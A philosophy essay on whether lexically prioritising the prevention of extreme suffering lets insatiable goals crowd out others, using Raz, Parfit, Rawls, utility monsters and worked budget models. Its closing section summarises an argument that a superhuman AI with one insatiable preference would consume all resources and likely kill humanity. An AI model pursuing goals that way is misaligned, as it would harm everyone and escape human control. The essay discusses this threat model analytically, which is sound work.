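# Lexical priority for suffering and the problem of insatiable goals

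## The problem and the ideas it rests on

People and institutions usually have several goals and too little money for all of them. Some goals can be fully achieved. Once every child in a town has a place at a school, for example, more places add nothing. But however much a government spends on preventing suffering, some suffering remains, and however well it protects its population against catastrophe, it could protect them a little better. Philosophers and decision theorists ask what happens when someone pursues both kinds of goal together, and in particular whether all the resources will go to the endless one. The question matters most for moral views that put preventing the worst suffering ahead of all else, because that goal may never be fully achieved.

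Insatiable goals are informally called "infinitely hungry". Philosophers use Joseph Raz's term, "insatiable principles". According to Edward's (2022) summary of Raz in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, people can satisfy a satiable principle completely, but can always satisfy an insatiable one to a higher degree.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend each year and three goals: preventing extreme suffering (suffering so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable), lowering the risk of human extinction, and supporting schools and the arts. Its first grants for suffering and extinction do a great deal of good, for example by paying for morphine where dying patients have none, or for better detection of new pandemics. Later grants do less good, but they always do some, because there is always another patient to treat or another small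 risk to reduce. If the trustees fund other goals only when money can no longer prevent any extreme suffering, schools and the arts will never get a grant. This is called crowding out, which happens when one goal takes up resources that would otherwise have gone to others.

The trustees could instead ask where the next million would add the most value. A goal's marginal value is the value added by the next unit of resources spent on it. If the cheap ways of preventing suffering have run out and the theatre is about to close, the next million might add more value at the theatre. So the fact that a goal can always use more money does not determine how much it should get. That depends on how fast its marginal value falls and on the rule the trustees use to combine their goals.

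Robert Nozick made famous a similar problem about people rather than goals. His "utility monsters", as Barabo describes them, are thought experiments in which the best outcome by utilitarian standards gives one over-consuming person most or all of the value and leaves everyone else with little or none. The same arithmetic applies to the foundation, but the result may not be unfair in the same way. The people a utility monster deprives have a complaint of their own, but when a goal is neglected, only the people who would have gained from it can complain.

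### Several values at once

Whether the theatre's closure is a loss depends partly on how many values there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monism as the claim that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralism as the claim that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to some "supervalue" behind them. The trustees' budget has three lines, but they could still be monists if they fund clinics and theatres alike only because both produce well-being.

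For monists of that kind, an empty arts budget is no moral loss as long as the money produced more well-being elsewhere. Pluralists disagree. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can rationally regret the option she rejected even when she chose rightly, because the better option lacked something the other one offered. Thomas Hurka replied that monists can have regrets too. If one person gets ten units of pleasure and another gets none, a monist can regret that the second person missed the five she could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts this but doubts that the regret is moral, since a monist about pleasure counts only the total. That seems right, and it means that crowding out is mainly a problem for pluralists, because a monist loses nothing of moral value to her when her single value absorbs the whole budget.

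Pluralism alone does not tell the trustees how to divide the money. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) called pluralism without priority rules "intuitionism". People who follow it balance first principles by asking what seems most nearly right. His example has two principles, one favouring the greatest total satisfaction and the other favouring equality. Two people can accept both principles and still disagree about which society is more just, because they weight the principles differently. Rawls did not think intuitionism was irrational, and thought it might even be true. But he called it "half a conception" of justice, because rational discussion stops when people cannot explain their weights. The trustees could work this way, using their judgement each year, but this would neither guarantee the arts a share nor rule one out.

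### Weighted sums and lexical priority

A weighted sum replaces that judgement with a formula. The trustees give each goal a weight, multiply the value they expect to achieve under each goal by its weight, add up the results and pick the plan with the highest total. With *S* for suffering prevented, *X* for extinction risk removed and *A* for value in schools and the arts, and with weights of 5, 4 and 1, the total is

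V = 5*S* + 4*X* + 1*A*.

With weights of 5, 4 and 1, a plan that achieves 10 on suffering, 8 on extinction and 0 on the arts scores 50 + 32 + 0 = 82. A plan that achieves 9, 8 and 6 scores 45 + 32 + 6 = 83, so it ranks higher. Its six units of art outweigh the one unit of suffering prevention it gives up, though four units would not. Under this rule, every goal has an exchange rate with every other. The weights apply to value, not dollars, so a weight of 5 does not mean that suffering should get five times the arts budget.

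Fixed weights are the simplest way to trade goals against each other, and many people would want something more flexible. Rawls pictured trade-offs with indifference curves, lines that connect arrangements someone judges equally just. These lines would be straight if two principles had fixed weights, but Rawls drew them curved because he assumed that the less equality there is, the larger the gain in total satisfaction people demand before they will give up more equality.

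Lexical priority is a ranking without exchange rates, in which any gain on the first goal, however small, beats any gain on a later one. The name comes from the dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" because *a* comes before *b*, and the second letters matter only when the first letters match. Pairs of numbers can be ranked the same way, except that the higher number wins. If the first number stands for extreme suffering prevented and the second for everything else the foundation achieves, then (3, 0) beats (2, 1000), and would still win if the 1000 were a billion. The second number matters only when the first numbers tie, so (3, 5) beats (3, 4). In general, (*a*, *b*) beats (*c*, *d*) if *a* is greater than *c*, or if *a* equals *c* and *b* is greater than *d*.

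No fixed weight on the first goal, however large, lets a weighted sum reproduce this ranking for every possible gain. For (2.1, 0) to beat (2, 1000) in a weighted sum, the first goal needs more than 10,000 times the weight of the second. For (2.01, 0) to win, it needs more than 100,000 times the weight, and the required weight keeps growing without limit as the gain shrinks. Rawls makes the point in economic terms when he says that a lexical ordering violates the assumption of continuity. But if the first number moves only in whole steps and the second can never exceed 1000, a weight of 1001 on the first reproduces the lexical ranking exactly. A trustee who gives suffering an enormous weight and a trustee who gives it lexical priority might therefore agree on every grant they ever consider, and still disagree about what to do if the possible gains for the arts were larger.

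People who design systems with competing objectives use both the weighted sum and the lexicographic method. Ogunleye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Homotopy Continuation Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization*, class both as classical methods that require someone to specify preferences in advance. Those preferences are the weights in a weighted sum and the order of the goals in a lexical ranking. Trustees who choose lexical priority therefore do not have to set weights, but they still have to make a value judgement.

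Lexical order appealed to Rawls because it removes the need to balance principles, though he admitted that it "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment." He finds the idea in John Stuart Mill and in Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in 1755 that higher kinds of pleasure may be worth more than lower kinds, however intense or long the lower ones are. James Griffin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, made a more modest claim: people seem to rank *a certain amount* of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low level. Unlike strict lexical priority, this leaves open that a tiny amount of the better thing might be outweighed by enough of the worse thing.

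### Suffering-focused ethics

The views discussed here give first priority to preventing something bad, rather than to something good as Hutcheson and Mill do, and the reasons for this need their own defence. These views belong to a wider family, suffering-focused ethics, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) defines as moral views that place primary or particular importance on preventing suffering. The center, which itself endorses such a view, adds that most of them are pluralistic, meaning that they also give moral weight to other things.

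Knutsson and Vinding, who also defend suffering-focused views, describe a range of them. Strong negative utilitarianism, at one end, holds that the only aim is to minimise suffering or ill-being. Weaker versions also count positive well-being but generally treat suffering as more important. Some authors combine a duty to reduce suffering with other duties and rights, and some apply the priority only to politics, leaving people freer in private life. Knutsson and Vinding think no sharp line separates suffering-focused views from others.

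A view on which art matters for its own sake, but lexically after extreme suffering, is pluralist by any ordinary definition, yet it may still give no resources to art, including the theatre. However, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* argues that suffering-focused views do not in practice override everything else at every opportunity to reduce suffering, even where reducing suffering is the only ultimate concern. Other things can help reduce suffering, so a foundation with that single concern might well pay for a school that trains nurses. But it would be paying for the nurses' effect on suffering, and a sculpture prize would need a similar justification, which won't much reassure someone who thinks that art matters for its own sake.

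### Two thresholds

Discussions of these views use the word "threshold" for two different things. The severity threshold is the degree of suffering above which suffering takes lexical priority. It is part of lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Negative utilitarianism* places between the strong lexical form and the weak form. On this view, some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness, but the rest can be outweighed by enough happiness. The entry's phrase "some amount" of suffering could also describe a large total of small pains, whereas the severity threshold measures how bad things get for a sufferer.

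The sufficiency threshold is the level at which a goal has been met well enough to move on to the next one. Rawls sets it as high as possible, so a principle in his lexical order comes into play only when people have fully satisfied the earlier ones or when the earlier ones do not apply. He can set it that high because he puts equal liberty first and supposes that a society can achieve it.

The foundation's trustees use the severity threshold to sort applications. A request for pain relief in terminal cancer goes into the priority pile, and a request for help with sore knees into the general pile, where it competes with the theatre's request. The trustees use the sufficiency threshold to decide when they may stop working through the priority pile, perhaps once nine in ten dying patients in the region can get morphine.

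Setting one threshold does not set the other. The trustees could shrink the priority pile by raising the severity threshold until only the worst agony qualified. But if one more priority application always arrived before the money ran out, they would still never reach the general pile. They could also drop the severity threshold, treat all suffering alike, and still move on to the arts at some agreed level. A lexical threshold is defined only by the severity at which priority begins, so it includes no stopping point, although its name may suggest one.

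### Ranking outcomes and deciding what to do

Knutsson and Vinding stress the difference between which scenario would be best, a question of what philosophers call axiology, and what anyone should do. A lexical ranking of outcomes concerns only the first question, so it does not by itself settle how the money should be spent. Suppose the trustees have promised a school five years of funding. They might agree that the outcome would be better if the money went to pain relief and still think it wrong to break the promise.

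A second distinction is between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who constantly tries to produce the best consequences may fail for that reason, so a consequentialist can recommend another way of making decisions. If the trustees chose badly whenever they reopened the whole budget, fixed shares for each goal might prevent more suffering than a fresh calculation for each grant.

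The priority can also be part of the rule for action from the start. Knutsson and Vinding report the Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs, which Ragnar Ohlsson proposed in 1979. It forbids benefiting people with acceptable lives at the expense of someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Whether the principle would require the theatre to close depends on what "at the expense of" means. If it covers only harm that the foundation causes, the trustees can easily obey the principle and still fund what they like. If it also covers suffering that they could have paid to prevent, the principle could rule out nearly every arts grant they make.

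So a lexical ranking determines how the budget is spent only with further assumptions. In the simplest case, a trustee thinks that their only duty is to bring about the best outcome, and applies the ranking directly to each grant.

### What "unstable" may mean

Someone who looks at the foundation's three goals may feel that the mixture cannot last. The word "unstable" can express at least four different complaints:

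- The other goals get nothing. The trustees spend all $100 million on suffering and extinction, and the theatre closes.
- The other goals' share shrinks as resources grow. Suppose that schools and the arts can make good use of $10 million and no more. That is a tenth of the present budget, and a hundredth of a budget of $1 billion.
- A small change of weights reverses the allocation. Suppose that a million dollars always buys one unit of value, whether it goes to suffering or to extinction risk, and however many millions went before. With weights of 1.00 for suffering and 0.99 for extinction, a weighted sum sends every dollar to suffering. If the trustees raise the second weight to 1.01, every dollar moves to extinction.
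- Later priorities never apply. The foundation's charter puts the arts after extreme suffering in a lexical order, and since the trustees can always prevent a little more suffering, the clause about the arts never decides a grant.

One of these complaints can be sound even if another is not. A theatre with a shrinking share of the budget may still receive every dollar it can use, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that. A theatre that gets nothing under a weighted sum could regain its funding with a better proposal or a larger weight. Under a lexical order with an insatiable first goal, a better proposal would not help unless the options tied exactly on suffering. The reversal should worry even a trustee who cares nothing for the arts, because she could move the whole budget from reducing suffering to preventing extinction by revising a weight she was never very sure of.

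## What makes a goal insatiable

The trustees might never finish treating patients because new ones keep arriving. They might never finish reducing the risk of extinction because each grant removes only part of the remaining risk. Both goals could always use more money, but what the trustees can do about that depends on the reason.

### Satiable and diminishing principles

Raz, a legal and political philosopher, distinguished satiable from insatiable principles in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (Huseby, 2017) quotes his test: a principle is satiable if, once people have perfectly met its demands, nothing that happens, or might have happened, could satisfy it any further. "Feed everyone in the town" passes this test, and "produce as much pleasure as possible" fails it. Raz thought the principle of making people happy was satiable too. According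 to Edward, Raz criticised utilitarians for interpreting it as a principle of maximising pleasure, and some egalitarians for treating insatiable principles as fundamental.

Raz also distinguished diminishing principles from non-diminishing ones. On the usual reading, a diminishing principle's demands weaken as people come closer to satisfying it. A starving man, for example, has a stronger claim to a meal than a man who has only missed lunch. This is why Swift, in *Political Philosophy*, can discuss diminishing principles alongside priority to the worse off, among positions that look egalitarian but are not.

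A principle can be satiable without being diminishing, or the reverse. A duty to repay $100 is satiable but not diminishing, since the debtor owes the last dollar just as much as the first. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters less the better off its recipient already is. This makes it diminishing, but in its usual form it is not satiable, because benefits never stop mattering. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes the doctrine of sufficiency roughly as the view that each person should have enough. That doctrine is satiable, and it is also diminishing if people's claims weaken as they get closer to having enough.

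Raz claimed that all the principles at the foundation of morality and politics are both diminishing and satiable. He called this a "sweeping conclusion" and admitted that he could support it only by showing that it held for one popular candidate. One example is weak support for a claim about every fundamental principle. But if the claim were true, it would help the case for funding the theatre, because once people had satisfied one principle, they could spend the remaining money on others.

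Huseby distinguishes satiable values from satiable principles. A value is satiable if someone can have all of it there is to have. A principle is satiable if it sets a level that counts as enough, even if more of the value is possible. His example is autonomy. A person can be completely free of coercion, but she can always have more options and better powers of deliberation. On behalf of those who think autonomy is satiable, Huseby replies that at some point more options would make no difference to how she lives, so her autonomy would be complete for practical purposes. If she still enjoyed having the extra options, that would be a different benefit. Similarly, he says, more vitamin D might give a perfectly nourished person a nice tan, but it would not make her better nourished.

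The trustees can therefore adopt a satiable principle about a good that has no natural end, such as "nine in ten dying patients should be able to get morphine", but it is difficult to justify setting the threshold at nine. Huseby notes that a value people can have in full avoids this problem, because the threshold is the point at which they have all of it.

### The lifeguard

Edward thinks Raz's later work rules out Raz's earlier claim about satiable foundations. In 2003 Raz discussed a lifeguard who sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and cannot save them all. The usual argument for saving the three is that there is no reason to do the impossible, and that three lives are worth more than two. Raz argued instead that each life has equal value, so the lifeguard has reason to save all five. He cannot fully comply with that reason, but the closer he comes the better,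 and saving three comes closer than saving two.

So Raz accepted that reason can demand something impossible. Edward supposes that the obvious motive for believing that fundamental principles are satiable is that people ought to do only what they can do, so these principles must be ones that people can completely fulfil. Raz cannot rely on that thought if he also accepts that reason demands the rescue of all five. Edward expects someone to reply with "some subtle distinction" between impossible demands and insatiable principles, but doubts that Raz could accept impossible demands while ruling out insatiable principles.

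The distinction does not seem very subtle to me. "Save everyone who is drowning" is a satiable principle that this lifeguard happens to be unable to satisfy. Two lifeguards could have saved all five swimmers and completed the task, but no number of lifeguards could complete the task of maximising pleasure. Edward's objection works against anyone whose only reason for believing in satiable foundations is that "ought" implies "can", but Edward supplied that reason himself.

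This defence of Raz does little to help the theatre, though. If a principle can be satiable even when its complete fulfilment is far out of reach, then acting on a satiable principle can also use up all of the foundation's money. A goal that more resources would always advance can therefore rest on a principle that is satiable in Raz's sense.

### Four properties of endless goals

When people call a goal endless, they may have any of four properties in mind:

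- Its value has no upper bound. With enough resources, the total value achieved would pass any number someone cared to name.
- Its marginal value never reaches zero. Each extra dollar adds something, however little.
- It has a target that nobody can reach.
- It has a target that nobody can be certain of having reached.

The first two are distinct, though people often confuse them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) illustrates the difference with two series. He applies them to the value of extra lives, but they work equally well for grants. Suppose successive grants add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total passes 2 at the fourth grant and 10 at the 12,367th, and eventually passes any number. Now suppose they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every grant still adds something, but the total never reaches 2.

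Being unable to reach a target is different from being unsure whether you have reached it. Suppose a team clearing landmines has removed the last mine from a field but does not know it. Another sweep will find nothing, though it might lower the team's estimate of the chance that a mine remains from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It can still be reasonable for the team to keep paying for sweeps, even though it has already reached its target.

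Supplying a hospital patient with oxygen is a goal with none of the four properties. Her blood can carry only so much, extra oxygen eventually does harm, and a nurse can measure when she has enough. So a hospital could give oxygen lexical priority over everything else it buys and still have money left for beds.

Whether happiness is an insatiable goal depends on what is being counted. If happiness means a life that is going well, as Raz seems to have thought, a person can simply be happy, and the principle then requires nothing more for her. Pleasure has no such obvious limit. Even if each person's happiness has a limit, the total has none as long as there can always be more happy people.

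Unlike pleasure, suffering has a natural zero, since nobody can suffer less than not at all. In a fixed group of people, the foundation can at most remove all suffering, so the value of preventing it has an upper bound. Zero is also a clear target, although no realistic budget would reach it, and the trustees could not be sure they had reached it because people can suffer in private. But if new people keep being born, there is no fixed limit to the suffering the foundation could prevent over time.

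The thousandth patient's relief from agony is worth as much as the first patient's, but the next million dollars does less good than the last because the trustees have already helped the patients who were cheapest to reach. Someone who says that preventing suffering has diminishing marginal value should mean the value of the money, unless they think that later patients matter less.

Survival has a ceiling for a different reason: a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 16%, and every $10 million halves whatever risk remains. The first grant brings the risk down to 8%, the second to 4% and the third to 2%. However much the trustees spend, they can never gain more than 16 percentage points, and the first grant alone achieves half of that. The tenth grant lowers the risk by only one chance in 6,400, but it still lowers it. If the trustees' rule is to fund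 other things only when money can no longer reduce the risk, they will spend the whole $100 million on survival, and they would do the same with $100 billion.

So a goal with bounded value can still absorb any budget, while one with unbounded value may receive only part of it. Suppose successive grants to an unbounded goal add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The hundredth grant adds only 1/100, so trustees who compare marginal values will prefer to give it to a theatre, where it would add 1/50.

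An unreachable target takes the whole budget only if more money keeps bringing it closer, and real risks may not keep halving. If part of the risk comes from something that no known measure can affect, grants will stop helping while the risk is still above zero. The trustees could then justifiably move on to the arts, even though the target is out of reach, because more money would not reduce the risk any further.

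### One insatiable person

The utility monster in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gains enormously more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose, so under utilitarianism it ends up with nearly everything. Nozick thought this result counted against the theory.

The monster's share depends on how much it gains from each extra unit of a resource. An imaginary village has 100 people, a monster and 200 loaves of bread. A villager gains 10 units of happiness from a first loaf, 4 from a second and less after that, while the monster gains 20 from every loaf. Total happiness is highest if the monster eats all 200.

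Now suppose that each loaf gives the monster half as much as the one before, so that it gains 20 units, then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. It is still insatiable, since every loaf adds something, but the best distribution gives it only three loaves, because a fourth would add 2.5 units for the monster and 4 for a villager who already had one loaf. Suppose instead that the monster gains 20 units from each of its first 200 loaves and nothing from any more. This monster is satiable, but the best distribution leaves everyone else to starve.

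The utility monster example requires someone whose gains stay higher than everyone else's until the supply of resources runs out. It also assumes that gains to different people are comparable and that only the total matters. An insatiable appetite is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to be a utility monster.

### A newly discovered need

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described utility monsters as "basically one-man bottomless pits". In *Bottomless Pits Of Suffering*, Alexander (2014) first asks whether it would have been better if the medieval Church had spent all its money on the poor and built no cathedrals or Sistine Chapel, a dilemma close to the trustees' own. He was surprised by how many people chose the cathedrals, and suspected that this was partly because people can still see and touch them but can't see the peasants who were starving.

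He then imagines a happy and prosperous town whose people sometimes chip in a few dollars for someone who has fallen ill. An explorer discovers a pit outside the town where hundreds of people live in extreme misery. The Pit Gods will release some of them in return for lavish sacrifices. Helping would now mean giving up the town's prosperity for strangers nobody had known about a week earlier, so the townspeople have the explorer cover the pit with a tarp and go on with their lives.

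Alexander thinks nursing homes and prisons are real pits of this kind. He has seen elderly patients attempt suicide solely to get out of their nursing homes, and he cites an estimate that at least 5% of prisoners are raped each year. Fixing either problem would be expensive, and most of the people it helped would be out of public view.

The story shows that a moral view can seem moderate only because of what its holders happen to know. The discovery didn't change the townspeople's values, but their old budget depended on not knowing what they discovered. I think this is a reason to distrust the feeling that a view is too demanding, because the townspeople didn't have that feeling before the discovery, when their bill was smaller but the people in the pit were no better off.

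The pit in the story holds hundreds of people, so if each release required the same sacrifice, the town could empty it and return to its old life. The sacrifices would go on forever only if new prisoners kept arriving or the sacrifice per prisoner rose so steeply that the town could never free the last ones. Even then, a utilitarian town would stop once a release reduced well-being at home by more than it produced. Nursing homes and prisons seem to require very large sacrifices rather than endless ones, although each generation would have to make them again.

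Critics of the concept of need have raised a similar worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites Minogue's 1963 argument that appeals to need can justify expanding the scope of government indefinitely, at the expense of individual freedom. Other critics it cites argue that a claim of need always refers to some further end. If they are right, a particular need stops when that end is met. For example, a patient who needs morphine to be free of pain needs no more of it once she is, though there may be no end to the number of patients who need it.

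The pit's demands are harder to refuse than the monster's. Someone who gives priority to the worse off can refuse a well-fed monster, because its claim to another loaf is weaker than a hungry villager's. But the same priority strengthens the claims of the people in the pit. Raz's diminishing principles would therefore limit what the monster receives, but not what the town must give to the people in the pit.

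Alexander does not claim to have an answer. He says it is hard to rule out these cases while keeping the intuition that people should worry about those in nursing homes and jails. He is wary of contractualism, which bases morality on what people would agree to, because everyone outside prison could agree to look after one another and ignore the prisoners.

### Limiting the value of good lives but not the badness of suffering

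Chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons* examines a theory that puts a bounded good and an unbounded evil into the same calculation. Parfit was trying to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people all have excellent lives. If extra lives worth living always add value, and this value has no limit, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit, like most people, found this hard to accept.

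A natural solution is to put an upper limit on the value of having more happiness, or more good lives, in any period. Above that limit, a larger population cannot make up for a lower quality of life. Parfit thought most people already believe something like this about the present world, whose population is in the billions.

Parfit then asks whether there could be a similar limit for suffering, and compares two imaginary hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer agony just as great for fifty years minus a day. If extra suffering stopped mattering above some limit, the agony of the additional millions might not be bad at all. Parfit calls this much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. In his view, it is always bad if one more person has to endure extreme agony, and just as bad however many others are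 already enduring it.

This limits how much happiness can count, but not how much suffering can. Parfit first shows that such a theory implies what he calls the Ridiculous Conclusion. According to the theory, a large enough population whose members all have much better lives than people have now, but whose lives each contain some intense suffering, would be worse than ten billion people with lives of today's average quality. This is because the suffering keeps adding up after extra happiness has stopped counting.

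He avoids this by separating suffering within a life worth living (compensated) from suffering within a life not worth living (uncompensated). On the revised theory, an extra person whose life contains some suffering but is well worth living does not make the outcome worse, and only uncompensated suffering accumulates without limit.

The revised theory still leads to the Absurd Conclusion. Parfit imagines an enormous number of future people, nearly all with excellent lives. In every ten billion, one person has a disease that makes him suffer and have a life not worth living. He compares an outcome in which all these people live in the same century, on many planets, with one in which each group of ten billion lives in a different century.

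Suppose, for illustration, that ten billion excellent lives in one century are worth 100, that further good lives in the same century add nothing, and that each life of uncompensated suffering counts as −1. Now consider 1,000 groups of ten billion people, with one such sufferer in each. If each group lives in a different century, each century is worth 100 − 1 = 99, and the total is 99,000. If all the groups live in the same century, the good lives are still worth only 100, but the suffering counts as −1,000, for a total of −900. The outcome changes from very good to very bad even though only the timing of the lives differs.

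Parfit could not believe that timing mattered this much. He explained the result this way: "Badness that could be unlimited must be able to outweigh limited goodness." The example gives suffering neither lexical priority nor a large weight, since one terrible life counts for only a hundredth of a good century. Suffering still outweighs happiness because it can keep adding to the total after happiness no longer can.

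Applying the limit to the whole of history instead of to each century could remove the oddity about timing, because both outcomes would then score −900. But a long future in which all but one in ten billion people flourish would be worse than no future at all, and someone who disliked the Absurd Conclusion is unlikely to find this implication much better.

Parfit responded by dropping the asymmetry. He saw no plausible way to limit the badness of suffering, so he removed the limit on the value of good lives, which brought back the threat of the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, so they don't need a limit to avoid it. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends the conclusion as true and claims that the most compelling argument for it is implicit in Parfit's own book.

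Parfit considered two other ways to avoid it. The first holds that lives below a certain quality add no value to the outcome, even if they are worth living for the people who have them. The second, which he called the Lexical View, holds that extra lives worth living always add value, but that no number of mediocre lives could be as valuable as one blissful life. On either view, if nearly everyone in the future had a life just below the chosen level, and one person in ten billion had a life of uncompensated suffering, that future would be worse than one with no people at all. Lowering the level makes this less absurd, but then a huge population with lives only slightly above the level would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit concluded that he had only partly solved the problem.

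## When one insatiable goal takes over a weighted sum

Parfit's example compared the totals of a limited good and an unlimited evil. Trustees dividing a budget need to compare only marginal values, so a goal of limited value can still deserve the first few grants.

### Dividing a budget between two goals

Let A now stand for preventing extreme suffering and B for schools and the arts, and leave extinction aside. The foundation has *R* million dollars. If it spends *y* on B, it has *R* − *y* left for A, and the trustees look for the *y* that makes

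V = *a*(*R* − *y*) + *b*(*y*)

as large as possible. Here *a* and *b* give the value that each goal yields for a given sum of money, with the trustees' weights already multiplied in.

Suppose that under some plan the last million spent on A adds 3 to the total, while another million for B would add 5. The trustees should then move a million from A to B, for a gain of 2. They can keep improving the plan this way until a million adds the same amount to either goal. So if the best plan funds both goals, their marginal values are equal: *a*′(*R* − *y*) = *b*′(*y*).

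B gets nothing if even its first million would add less to the total than the last million for A, because moving money from A to B would then lower the total. Economists call this a corner solution.

The rule also assumes that marginal values don't rise as spending grows. Suppose the trustees have 10 to spend, and spending on each goal produces value equal to the square of the amount spent. An even split makes the marginal values equal, but its total of 25 + 25 = 50 is the lowest of any way to divide the money. Spending all 10 on either goal gives 100. Building two half-theatres instead of one whole theatre would be a mistake of this kind.

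In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the English economist Jevons called the value of the last small addition to a stock its "final degree of utility", and complained that economists confused it with total utility. He pointed out that people cannot live without water, yet usually set no value on it, because they have so much that a little more is worth almost nothing to them. He thought that the wants for food, water and air could sink to zero, while for articles of taste, science or curiosity "there is hardly a limit". As food becomes plentiful, people therefore keep eating but turn to their less satiable wants.

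### A satiable goal beside a linear one

The foundation's budget can follow the same pattern. Suppose that schools and the arts can be worth at most 100, and that every $7 million or so halves whatever is still missing. The first $7 million brings B to about 50, the next to about 75, and so on. The formula is

*b*(*y*) = 100(1 − e^(−*y*/10)).

B is satiable only in the limit, since it approaches 100 but never reaches it. After $70 million, it is less than a tenth of a point short. B's marginal value is always a tenth of the remaining gap to 100. A is linear, so each million spent on preventing suffering adds 1, no matter how much has already been spent.

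Money does more good at B as long as a tenth of B's shortfall exceeds 1, that is, while B is more than 10 points short. The trustees should therefore fund B until it reaches 90, which takes 10 × ln 10, or about $23 million, and give everything after that to A.

| Budget ($ million) | B receives | B's share | Value of B | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 86 | 0 |
| 50 | 23 | 46% | 90 | 27 |
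| 100 | 23 | 23% | 90 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 90 | 977 |

With the smallest budget, the insatiable goal gets nothing. With larger budgets, B's share keeps falling, but its funding and value stay the same.

The theatre's director could still complain that B never gets past 90. Raising B from 90 to 99 would cost another $23 million. The trustees could add 23 by spending that money on A instead, so they never raise B to 99, even with $100 billion. It seems odd for so rich a foundation to leave a modest job nine-tenths done forever, and a pluralist might mind that more than the shrinking share.

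B gets less money as preventing suffering becomes more valuable per million. At 2 a unit, the trustees stop funding B at $16 million, when it is still 20 points short. At 5 a unit, B gets $7 million. At 10 or more, even B's first million is worth no more than a million spent on A, so B gets nothing, however large the budget is.

In this model, therefore, a better opportunity to prevent suffering threatens the theatre. If someone invented a way to deliver pain relief at a tenth of the cost, A would rise from 1 a unit to 10, and the theatre would lose its whole grant even though the foundation was no poorer. In Alexander's story of the pit, the explorer's discovery likewise gave the townspeople's money a new and much better use.

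A grant of zero doesn't always mean that a goal is unfunded. If other donors had already spent $40 million on schools and the arts, B would stand at 98, and the foundation's first million would add less than 0.2, so the trustees would be right to give it nothing. Finding out whether one goal is crowding out another requires looking at all the spending on both.

### Other rates of return

If both goals are linear, the whole budget goes to the one with the larger marginal value, and the allocation can reverse as it did between suffering and extinction risk. With those weights of 1.00 and 0.99, though, trustees who put $100 million into the wrong goal still achieve 99 units of value instead of 100. That should reassure a trustee who thinks her weights are roughly right, but not one who suspects that the second weight might really be 0.5 or 2.

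Suppose instead that both goals are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money spent on a goal adds the same amount of value. Both are still insatiable, with no upper bound on their value. If A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, their marginal values are 3/*x* and 1/*y*, where *x* is A's funding and *y* is B's. These are equal when *x* is three times *y*, so A gets 75% of the budget and B gets 25%, whether the budget is $50 million or $50 billion. Neither goal can end up with nothing, because the marginal value of a logarithmic goal rises without limit as its funding approaches zero. Small changes in the weights also have small effects. If the weights start out equal and one rises by 1%, only about 0.25% of the budget moves.

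In an intermediate case, A's value is the square root of the funding it receives, and B is satiable as before. A budget of $50 million gives B about $41 million. A budget of $1 billion gives it about $64 million, which brings it to 99.8% of its maximum, so the director can no longer complain about a missing tenth. B's share of the budget falls from 82% to 6.4%, but its funding grows because each extra million adds less to A's value than the one before.

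Which of these curves describes a real moral goal is partly an empirical question. Jevons held that people's desire for any commodity varies with how much of it they already have, so a linear goal would break his law. But he was writing about what people want to consume, whereas preventing suffering spreads its benefits over many people. The goal is linear as long as each new patient costs the same to treat as the last.

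A small donor will also see nearly constant returns even where returns diminish for the world as a whole. Suppose A's value is the square root of everyone's total spending on it, in millions of dollars, and others already spend $10 billion. The foundation's first million adds 0.00500 and its hundredth adds 0.00498, so A's value is practically linear in the foundation's spending. If others also fund B on a large scale, one goal again takes the foundation's whole budget. The other goal can still be funded, as long as different donors choose differently or respond when its marginal value rises.

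Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a very good future, applies the same mathematics to moral theories. Some theories put an upper limit on the total value of the universe. If the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, humanity can change that total only very slightly, and the theory's value curve is almost straight over such a small range. A theory with bounded value can then imply the same choices as an unbounded one.

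### The argument from one insatiable preference

A more sweeping claim about adding goals together appears in the debate about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they answer readers who hope that such an AI would take what it needed and stop. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

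1. Some preferences are satiable. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen.
2. Other preferences are much harder to satisfy. Someone who wants a better world would, they hope, go on improving it for a long time if the opportunities stayed cheap and easy.
3. A satiable preference and an insatiable one add up to an insatiable set of preferences.
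4. An AI would probably have many complicated preferences, and the more complicated they are, the likelier it is that at least one is insatiable.
5. Such an AI would therefore prefer to spend all of the universe's remaining resources on that one.

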